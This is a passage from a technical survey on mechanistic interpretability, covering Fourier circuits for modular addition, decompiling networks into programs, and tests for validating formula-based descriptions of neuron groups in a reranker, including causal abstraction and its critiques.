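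With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, and for $p = 101$ the gap would shrink to 0.002. Adding frequencies widens the gap because every frequency gives the right answer its highest score, while the wrong answers that score highly differ from one frequency to another.

### How a group of neurons multiplies

The derivation needs products, but a neuron without a gate only adds its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions, a network need not implement the formula literally. The easiest case to follow is a network whose neurons square their input. Suppose a neuron receives $\cos\alpha + \cos\beta$, where $\alpha = wa + \phi_1$ and $\beta = wb + \phi_2$. The phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are fixed offsets in the neuron's weights. Squaring gives

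$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta)^2 = \cos^2\alpha + \cos^2\beta + \cos(\alpha+\beta) + \cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

Only the third term depends on $a + b$. If the neuron's output weight for candidate $c$ is $\cos(wc + \phi_1 + \phi_2)$, this term contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b+c) + 2\phi_1 + 2\phi_2).$$

The first half, which doesn't contain a phase, is the score we want. The rest of the neuron's contribution depends on its phase, so it averages out over many neurons with random phases.

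*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the same weights work with ReLU, a function that sets negative inputs to zero. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. With ReLU, the average contribution is about 0.14 times the same cosine.

This is a real example of a group that has a simpler description than its members. No single neuron computes $\cos(w(a+b))$, but the neurons that share a frequency compute it together. The example also shows weaknesses in two methods discussed earlier. If two squaring neurons have the same value for one phase and differ by a quarter turn in the other, their activations have exactly zero correlation over all input pairs, so a co-activation score would give no reason to group them. Reducing the group to one value would lose half of what it computes, because choosing an answer requires both the cosine and the sine.

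### Later accounts of the same task

Newer studies mostly confirm the formula and add detail on how the neurons combine and how they form during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* measures how single-frequency neurons with aligned phases combine into the full calculation. It explains their emergence by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the outcome depends on the random starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a theory that predicts the order of events in a network with squaring neurons. In its demonstration, the researchers encoded the inputs with three waves of different strengths, and the network learned the waves in steps. They used $p = 20$, so the modulus need not be prime.

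Other kinds of networks learn similar solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) studies a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a hidden state. Projections of the final state fitted a combination of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ with relative errors of 0.7% and 0.5% for the two frequencies shown. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on compositional arithmetic had a neuron whose pre-activations almost exactly matched the predicted wave of frequency 11, but a match for one neuron doesn't show what share of the layer follows the theory.

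### Why this worked and what a reranker lacks

Three conditions made the derivation possible. The inputs are two whole numbers, so the researchers did not have to guess which quantities to put in the formula. The task also has an exact mathematical structure that waves express naturally, because adding a constant to the input only multiplies each complex wave by a constant. Finally, there are few enough possible inputs (10,201 pairs when $p = 101$) that a computer can check the formula on every one.

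A fine-tuned reranker meets none of these conditions for relevance. Its middle layers receive 4,096 mixed numbers instead of two named ones. Relevance has no known equivalent of the waves, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{16}$ four-word queries, even before counting the documents. The covered-query-term ratio has an exact formula, but fine-tuning adds it to neurons that already had other functions. A sensible intermediate step would be to train a small transformer from scratch on the ratio, derive its method from its weights, and look for the same method in the fine-tuned model.

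Large models may still contain some of the same parts. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites findings of wave-like features in pre-trained language models that perform arithmetic. But researchers have also found many small heuristics in such models, which suggests that these features are only part of the explanation.

### Programs from recurrent networks

Deriving a formula by hand takes a lot of work for each task, so several groups have tried to automate it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns recurrent networks into Python programs. It works in four steps:

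1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in an equivalent but simpler form.
3. Check whether the hidden states form separate clusters, which could stand for bits, or a regular grid, which could stand for whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that update these bits or numbers, by symbolic regression if necessary, and put them in a loop.

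Suppose a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. All the differences are multiples of 1.5, so the values equal $1.5n + 0.2$ with $n$ = 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can then work with $n$ and ignore the arbitrary scale and offset.

MIPS rediscovered the method taught in schools for adding binary numbers. Its program keeps one bit for the current digit and one for the carry. At each position it adds the two input bits and the old carry. The digit is 1 if the total is odd, and the new carry is 1 if the total is at least 2.

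The second step can make unreadable code readable. Without it, the program for summing the last five numbers had five variables that mixed with one another, and constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up, giving the same answers. Much of the apparent complexity came from arbitrary coordinates, as with the signs and scales of gated neurons.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. At least 15 of the 32 tasks that MIPS solved only involve copying, adding or subtracting earlier inputs. MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, on running minimum and maximum, and on all three tasks that ask for the most frequent number.

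Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures to two main causes. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorted the grid, so MIPS assigned the wrong whole number to a few states and no exact formula fitted. Other networks stored information in continuous values, which MIPS can't represent. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so none of the failures came from poor learning.

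The Discrete Transformer, whose restricted MLPs suit symbolic regression, can handle continuous values. Zhang and colleagues describe its attention heads by testing whether each one copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula until only the inputs remain. They report results comparable to those of MIPS on the tasks both methods can attempt.

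### Programs from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts with small GPT-2-style transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In the version used in the paper, one operation selects positions in the text, another averages information from those positions, and a third applies a function at each position, as the MLP does.

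The model can be translated exactly into this language if its normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones. The translation is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path through the layers. Huang and colleagues therefore remove everything that has little effect on the output, then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. They count the resulting program as a success if it makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

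For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation has 16,201,616 lines and the final program has three. The final program averages over all positions to get each character's share of the string, then uses these shares as the scores for the answer. A one-layer model trained on the same task reduced to an equivalent program.

The outcome depended on whether a model that had trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens also worked on inputs of up to 150:

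| Kind of task | Works on longer inputs | Programs found | Fails on longer inputs | Programs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method found programs for 17 of 28 tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that models which generalise to longer inputs often contain a simple program, while the others probably rely on more complicated methods. The test is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because it includes longer inputs on which the other models fail, and a short program may not reproduce those failures. When the researchers kept to input lengths from training, they could translate some of these models into programs but not others, so the choice of inputs explains only part of the difference.

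The MLPs remain the hardest part to describe. In the sorting program, no library function could replace the MLP, so the researchers had to work out its role from sample inputs and outputs. Even a successful replacement describes the whole layer at one position and doesn't identify groups of neurons within it. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

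### Replacing vectors with symbolic structures

Another approach is to describe what a network's vectors represent without explaining how the network computes them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, do this with a method called DISCOVER. They treat an input as a set of "fillers", such as letters or words, each paired with a "role", such as "first" or "subject". If $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the formula for the whole representation is

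$$E = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b.$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. For example, let A and C be 1 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The string CA becomes (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). Adding the letters without roles would give 4 for both. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ then stretch, rotate and shift the result into the network's coordinates.

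McCoy and colleagues choose the roles by hand and train the vectors, along with $W$ and $b$, to match the network's representations. They then insert the formula's output into the network. In the first experiments, networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The formula's output replaced the entire output of the encoder (the first half of the network), and the second half had to generate the answer from it. The best role scheme counted positions from both ends of the list. With this scheme, accuracy averaged 97.3% in the worst of 12 combinations of task and architecture and above 99% in the others.

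A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours always did worse than the successful one, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. The success therefore doesn't come only from the large number of trained parameters. Giving every letter the same role also failed, as expected for tasks that depend on order.

The main test on a language model used GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three kinds of sentence transformation, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input at every token and every layer, leaving the fixed instructions unchanged. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original, with the largest gap on arithmetic.

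They also edited parts of the representation by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another. For instance, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. The model therefore uses at least some of the structure in the formula.

The formula describes how GPT-OSS represents the numbers and their places in the expression, but not how it calculates −34 from them. The model's own weights still do that. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how a network produces these representations or how later parts of the network use them. They also score the model by how many answers it gets right, so similar accuracy doesn't show that it still makes the same mistakes. This matters most for syllogisms, where the original model was right only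 76% of the time.

The symbols describe whole vectors, not groups of neurons. An edit changes every entry of a vector, and the method does not assume that a piece of information has its own entries. One could apply the same formula to the output vector of a neuron group, with query words as fillers and "matched" or "unmatched" as roles. If it fitted well, it would show which words the group responds to and how. But the trained vectors and $W$ contain many fitted constants, so the result would be much longer than a formula such as $2r - 0.5$.

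### Why weights in language models are hard to read

The waves in modular addition were visible in the weights because the network had little else to represent. In a language model, superposition also affects the residual stream, so the directions of features there overlap. Suppose three features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane. Any two are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of their unit vectors is −0.5. A neuron that reads the first feature therefore also picks up −0.5 times the second and third, which looks like a real connection in the weights even if those features have nothing to do with the neuron's function.

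In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output through more interpretable features. They then multiplied the model's matrices to calculate "virtual weights", the direct effects of every token, position and feature on every other unit that takes it as input.

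Reading a model's knowledge from its largest weights can be misleading. For the token "IN", as in the last part of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight to an output token promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

Another case shows that reading one path at a time can be misleading. For a feature that responds to line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from the token's position in the text, but position also reached the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancelled. The useful information was in the negative weights, which stopped the feature from responding to other kinds of whitespace.

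To separate real connections from interference, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each of the 331 million virtual weights affects the model's output. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects increased the prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a training error of about 3.3. That still leaves about 99 million virtual weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of ranking the weights.

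*Hedonic Neurons* uses interaction mass to follow coalitions between layers. This measure has the same weakness, because it counts interference as much as a real connection with the same weights and activations.

### Formulas from bilinear layers

Some of the difficulty comes from the nonlinear function in the MLP, and a different design can remove it. A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without SiLU, so each neuron's activation is just the product of two weighted sums:

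$$a_i = (w_{gate,i}\cdot h)(w_{in,i}\cdot h).$$

Shazeer's 2020 comparison of gated designs included this version. For any group of neurons $C$ and any direction $v$ that a later component reads, the projected output then has an exact formula that follows from the weights alone:

$$p_C = h^\top B_C\,h, \qquad B_C = \sum_{i\in C}(v\cdot w_{out,i})\,w_{gate,i}\,w_{in,i}^\top.$$

No data or search is necessary, and changing the arbitrary sign or scale of a neuron leaves $B_C$ unchanged. One can also rewrite the formula as a weighted sum of squares, each of which measures how far $h$ points in one direction:

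$$p_C = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot h)^2.$$

The directions $e_k$ are perpendicular, and the weights $\lambda_k$ show how much each one matters. A group of 28 neurons needs at most 56 directions, however many entries $h$ has. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, a short formula will be nearly exact.

Bilinear neurons also make modular addition simpler. One neuron can compute $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ and another $\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $\cos(w(a+b))$ without averaging over random phases.

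A bilinear layer still reads from a residual stream in which features overlap, so the directions $e_k$ can mix several features and the formula can include interference between them. Someone also has to find out what each direction represents before the formula can be interpreted in terms of queries and documents.

The formula doesn't apply directly to LLaMA or Mistral either. Their neurons use SiLU, which multiplies the gate product $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1, so they compute the bilinear product times this factor. The factor is 0.95 when $z$ is 3 but only 0.05 when $z$ is −3. The bilinear formula is therefore a good approximation when the group's gate products are strongly positive, and a poor one otherwise.

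## Testing a description against the model

A formula can closely fit a group's recorded values and still be wrong about what the group does in the model. The tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest. The first checks the formula's predictions on new inputs, and the last runs the model with the formula's predictions in place of the group's values.

### Predicting values on new inputs

A description should at least predict the group's value on test inputs that were not used to find it. For a reranker, all documents for the same query should be either in the test set or in the set used to find the description. Otherwise a formula can do well just by fitting peculiarities of queries that appear in both sets.

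Passing this test shows that the fit was not an accident of the original sample. But a formula can also pass if it computes a quantity that only correlates with the right one, or if it correctly describes a value that the rest of the model doesn't use.

The result also depends on how one scores the predictions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 scores for descriptions that are either true or false of each input. It tests each score by making descriptions that fit their units worse in two ways, both of which should lower a reliable score. The missing labels test removes the description from a random half of the inputs it applies to, which makes it too narrow, like "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the description applies to about twice as many, which makes it too broad, like "animal" for the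 same unit.

Many scores don't reflect a description's errors well, especially for units that are rarely on. Suppose a unit is on for 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a description is true of those 100 and 100 others. The description's accuracy is 99%, and its recall, the share of the unit's active inputs that it covers, is 100%. Its IoU is only 0.5, which reflects the error much better.

The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over eight sets of units from vision and language models.

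| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, with half the sample from the highest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores fell for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two other combinations of precision and recall. In a separate comparison on units with a known function, correlation was best at ranking right descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, and recall 0.67.

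These results weaken some of the evidence from earlier sections. Looking only at the inputs where a unit is most active measures recall. Ward and colleagues did this by having a language model judge the top 64 contexts, and Chowdhury and colleagues did it by calculating digit purity from the top 128 images. A group could have a purity of 1 for the digit 7 and still fail to respond to most 7s. Shafran and colleagues compared a feature's average response to sentences that fit its description with its response to neutral ones. This resembles the difference between mean activations, which often fails to detect that a description is too narrow. For example, the description "Python code" could pass this test even if the feature responds to all code.

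Correlation works well for rules but is too weak a test for formulas. It ignores scale and offset, so $r$ and $2r - 0.5$ get the same score. A formula predicts exact values, so the test should fix the formula's constants in advance and measure the error.

### Inputs on which rival formulas disagree

Ordinary test data rarely separate the ratio from the number of matched words. To find inputs that do, an analyst can fit every rival formula to the same data, calculate its predictions for a large pool of inputs, and keep the inputs where the predictions differ most. The differences need to be large compared with the formulas' usual error. If that error is 0.3, a difference of 0.1 is nearly useless, but a difference of 1.5 is usually decisive.

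Real queries and documents are better test inputs than artificial ones, because a group may respond unusually to unnatural text. Passing the test rules out only the rival descriptions that were listed, and the model may still not use the group's value.

### Changing the quantity that the formula names

One way to intervene is to edit the text. If a document contains "flights", "Oslo" and "winter" but not "cheap", the formula $2r - 0.5$ gives 1.0 for the query "cheap flights Oslo winter". Replacing an unrelated word with "cheap" should raise the group's value to 1.5. The document's length stays the same, so length can't explain the change.

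The other way is to leave the text alone and change the group. If $v$ is the direction used for the projected output $p_C$ and has length 1, the analyst replaces the group's output vector with

$$o_C' = o_C + (p^* - p_C)\,v,$$

where $p^*$ is the new value, here 1.5. If the model's score doesn't change, later layers ignore this value, however well the formula predicts it. If the score changes in the expected direction, they can use it. The change should usually be smaller than the one from editing the text, because the edit also affects other groups.

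Together, the two interventions connect the quantity to the group and the group to the score, but they do not show how much of the group's contribution the formula captures.

### The substitution test

To measure that contribution, an analyst runs the model on the same inputs three times: intact, with the group ablated, and with the formula's prediction in place of the group's value. The share of behaviour recovered is

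$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{substituted} - \text{ablated}}{\text{full} - \text{ablated}}.$$

Suppose the intact reranker has an NDCG@10 of 0.75, ablating the group lowers it to 0.61, and substituting the formula for the group gives 0.70. All figures in this example are invented. Substitution recovers 0.09 of the 0.14 lost to ablation, a share of 64%. A share of 0 means the formula does no better than ablation, and a share of 1 means it restores the full score.

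A formula for one number can't predict the part of the group's output at right angles to $v$, so the substituted run should also ablate that part when testing a description of the whole group. A fourth run that uses the group's measured value instead of the predicted one then shows the most we would expect an exact formula for the value to achieve. If this run scores 0.72, the single value recovers 79%. The missing 21% comes from reducing the group to one number, and only the drop from 79% to 64% comes from the formula.

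The share also depends on the kind of ablation:

| Ablation | Ablated score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.45 | 83% |
| Reverting | 0.61 | 64% |
| Averaging | 0.66 | 44% |

The substituted score is 0.70 in every row, so a more damaging ablation makes the formula look better. Reverting suits a description of what fine-tuning added, as long as the formula predicts the change from the base model. But in this example, using the group's average value would recover 36% of the loss from reverting, so the result for averaging is also worth reporting.

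The share is unreliable when ablation has a small effect. If ablation lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.74, an error of 0.005 in the substituted score changes the share by 50 percentage points.

A good average can also hide errors that cancel out. This is a particular risk for rerankers, because putting any useful relevance signal into the right direction may improve the ranking, even if the group never carried that signal. A comparison of individual scores avoids the problem:

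$$1 - \frac{\sum (s_{sub} - s_{full})^2}{\sum (s_{abl} - s_{full})^2}.$$

If ablation typically shifts a document's score by 0.20 and substitution shifts it by 0.10, the result is 75%. A formula does not get a higher result for improving the ranking by changing the model's scores.

No study discussed so far applies this test to a group of MLP neurons in a fine-tuned language model. Tan and colleagues came closest when they replaced whole MLP layers. Their ablation removed the layers, and the share was between 23% and 33%.

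A high share shows that the formula can replace the group on the tested inputs, but other formulas might also work, and this one might fail on other kinds of queries.

### Controls

Every test needs a comparison, because a flexible search can produce a fairly good result for almost any group. Repeating the whole procedure on random groups of the same size tests whether any 28 neurons would do as well. The comparison should use the prediction error or the number of points recovered, not the share recovered. Ablating a random group hardly changes the score, so the share would be mostly noise.

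Another control keeps the formula but gives it the wrong inputs, such as the number of matched words in another document for the same query. The predictions keep the same average and spread but no longer fit the document. If the model still scores 0.70 in the invented example, the formula contributes nothing specific to each document, and the score recovers because the restored values are of a typical size.

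To find out whether fine-tuning created the response, the analyst can record the same neurons in the base model. If the formula predicts their value equally well there, fine-tuning did not create the response, though it may have changed how strongly later layers use it.

A second fine-tuning run, with a different random seed and order of examples, can show whether a description holds beyond the first run. Both runs start from the same base weights, so one can compare the groups neuron by neuron. If the same formula reappears in different neurons, it may describe the ability correctly, but the neurons it applies to vary between runs.

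### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal theory for comparing a network with an algorithm through interventions. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same result as making the corresponding change inside the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The matching algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers yes if both checks give the same result. Two neurons in the network compute

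$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0, x_2 - x_1).$$

Both neurons are 0 exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair corresponds to the algorithm's first check. Neither neuron is enough by itself, because the first, for example, is also 0 when $x_2$ is larger.

An interchange intervention tests this correspondence by copying values from one run into another. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first check fails and the second succeeds, so the answer is no. For (1, 1, 0, 0), both neurons in the pair are 0. Copying these zeros into the run on the first input should change the network's answer to yes, as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

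The method would suit a reranker trained to output the covered-query-term ratio, the fraction of query words that appear in the document. If an analyst copies a group's value from a run on an eight-word query with three matches into a run on a four-word query, the output should be 0.75 (3/4) if the group encodes the match count and 0.375 (3/8) if it encodes the ratio.

According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate set of neurons for each variable, much like a division into coalitions. Many researchers relax this requirement because information in a network often doesn't line up with individual neurons. They transform a layer's vector with an invertible function called an alignment map, swap some of the new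 coordinates, and apply the inverse. They train the map so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

### Why almost any algorithm can pass

The main objection is that the map can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different vectors and that every layer can lead to every output. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input from its vector, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose a vector that makes the network give that answer.

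Unlike the theorem, the experiments also cover networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a complex map, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for Pythia models with random weights. The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the complex map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training.

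One reply is that a map that works only on familiar inputs has memorised them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed on the new names. Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, also argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This is only a partial answer, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

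Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's learning much more closely and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may also learn part of the task itself.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also make a model appear to have mechanisms it doesn't have. Suppose one direction in a layer reflects whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a map combines the two directions into one coordinate, swapping that coordinate makes the verb depend on the person's gender, a rule that English doesn't have. The researchers produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

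They also tested a more plausible mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a variable for carrying the one in addition. For 27 + 64, the model answers 91. If the carry value is replaced with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should become 81, and a trained map achieved this with high accuracy. But removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This drop is slightly larger than for random pairs of directions, whose removal left accuracy at 99.12% on average (± 0.13), but it is very small for a step that about 45% of such additions require. An intervention can therefore control an answer without showing how the model normally reaches it.

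*Parasite Features* recounts an earlier dispute about when such an intervention is misleading. Makelov and colleagues called interventions unfaithful if they rely on directions that don't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with such directions.

The objection is weaker against a formula for a fixed group of neurons. If the grouping is chosen in advance and $v$ comes from the model's own weights, there is no trained map. But the objection applies fully if someone trains the neurons' weights or $v$ to make the interventions succeed.

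### Several explanations for one network

Even without a flexible map, more than one explanation can pass a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning every part of it that connects the inputs to the output.

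One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

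Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the same network can align with the same algorithm in several ways.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four input combinations, apart from a little added noise. A formula for a reranker must fit thousands of queries and documents, which rules out far more alternatives. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but showed no clear further drop beyond four gates. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently,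 but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Having several working explanations may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model computes its answer. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as a causal reason for leaving out each component, or a combination of several tests. For neuron groups, it would be sensible to publish every formula that passes, along with its recovered share.

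### Compensation after ablation

The substitution test uses ablation to measure how much a group contributes, but other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. *Parasite Features* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such compensation in language models, and warns that a small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a component is unused.

Suppose a group normally contributes 0.14 to the reranker's performance, but a later layer makes up 0.10 of this when the group is missing. The measured drop is only 0.04, so an analyst might discard an important group. The recovered share also becomes unreliable, because the later layer may partly compensate for a substituted value too.

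To look for compensation, an analyst can record what each later component adds to the score in the intact and ablated runs. A component that depends on the group should contribute less after the ablation, while one that compensates should contribute more. The analyst can then hold the suspected component at its values from the intact run and repeat the ablation. If the drop in the score grows from 0.04 to 0.14, the component was compensating. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, because it would also block the normal route from a middle-layer group to the score.

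### Recognising what went wrong

Descriptions will often fail, and the right response depends on why. Sovrano and colleagues, for example, found a good rule for fewer than a quarter of their units.

| Failure | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Wrong grouping | Random groups of the same size do as well, or adding neurons from outside the group makes the description much more accurate |
| Wrong summary value | The formula predicts the value well, but even the measured value recovers little of the behaviour |
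| Confounded formula | Predictions are good on ordinary new inputs but fail where rival formulas disagree |
| Formula valid only on the training distribution | The error rises sharply on longer queries or another document collection, even where the listed rivals also fail |
| Compensation by other parts of the model | Ablation has little effect, but later components contribute more when the group is missing |
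| No short formula | Accuracy improves only slowly as formulas get longer, and different samples of the data give unrelated formulas |
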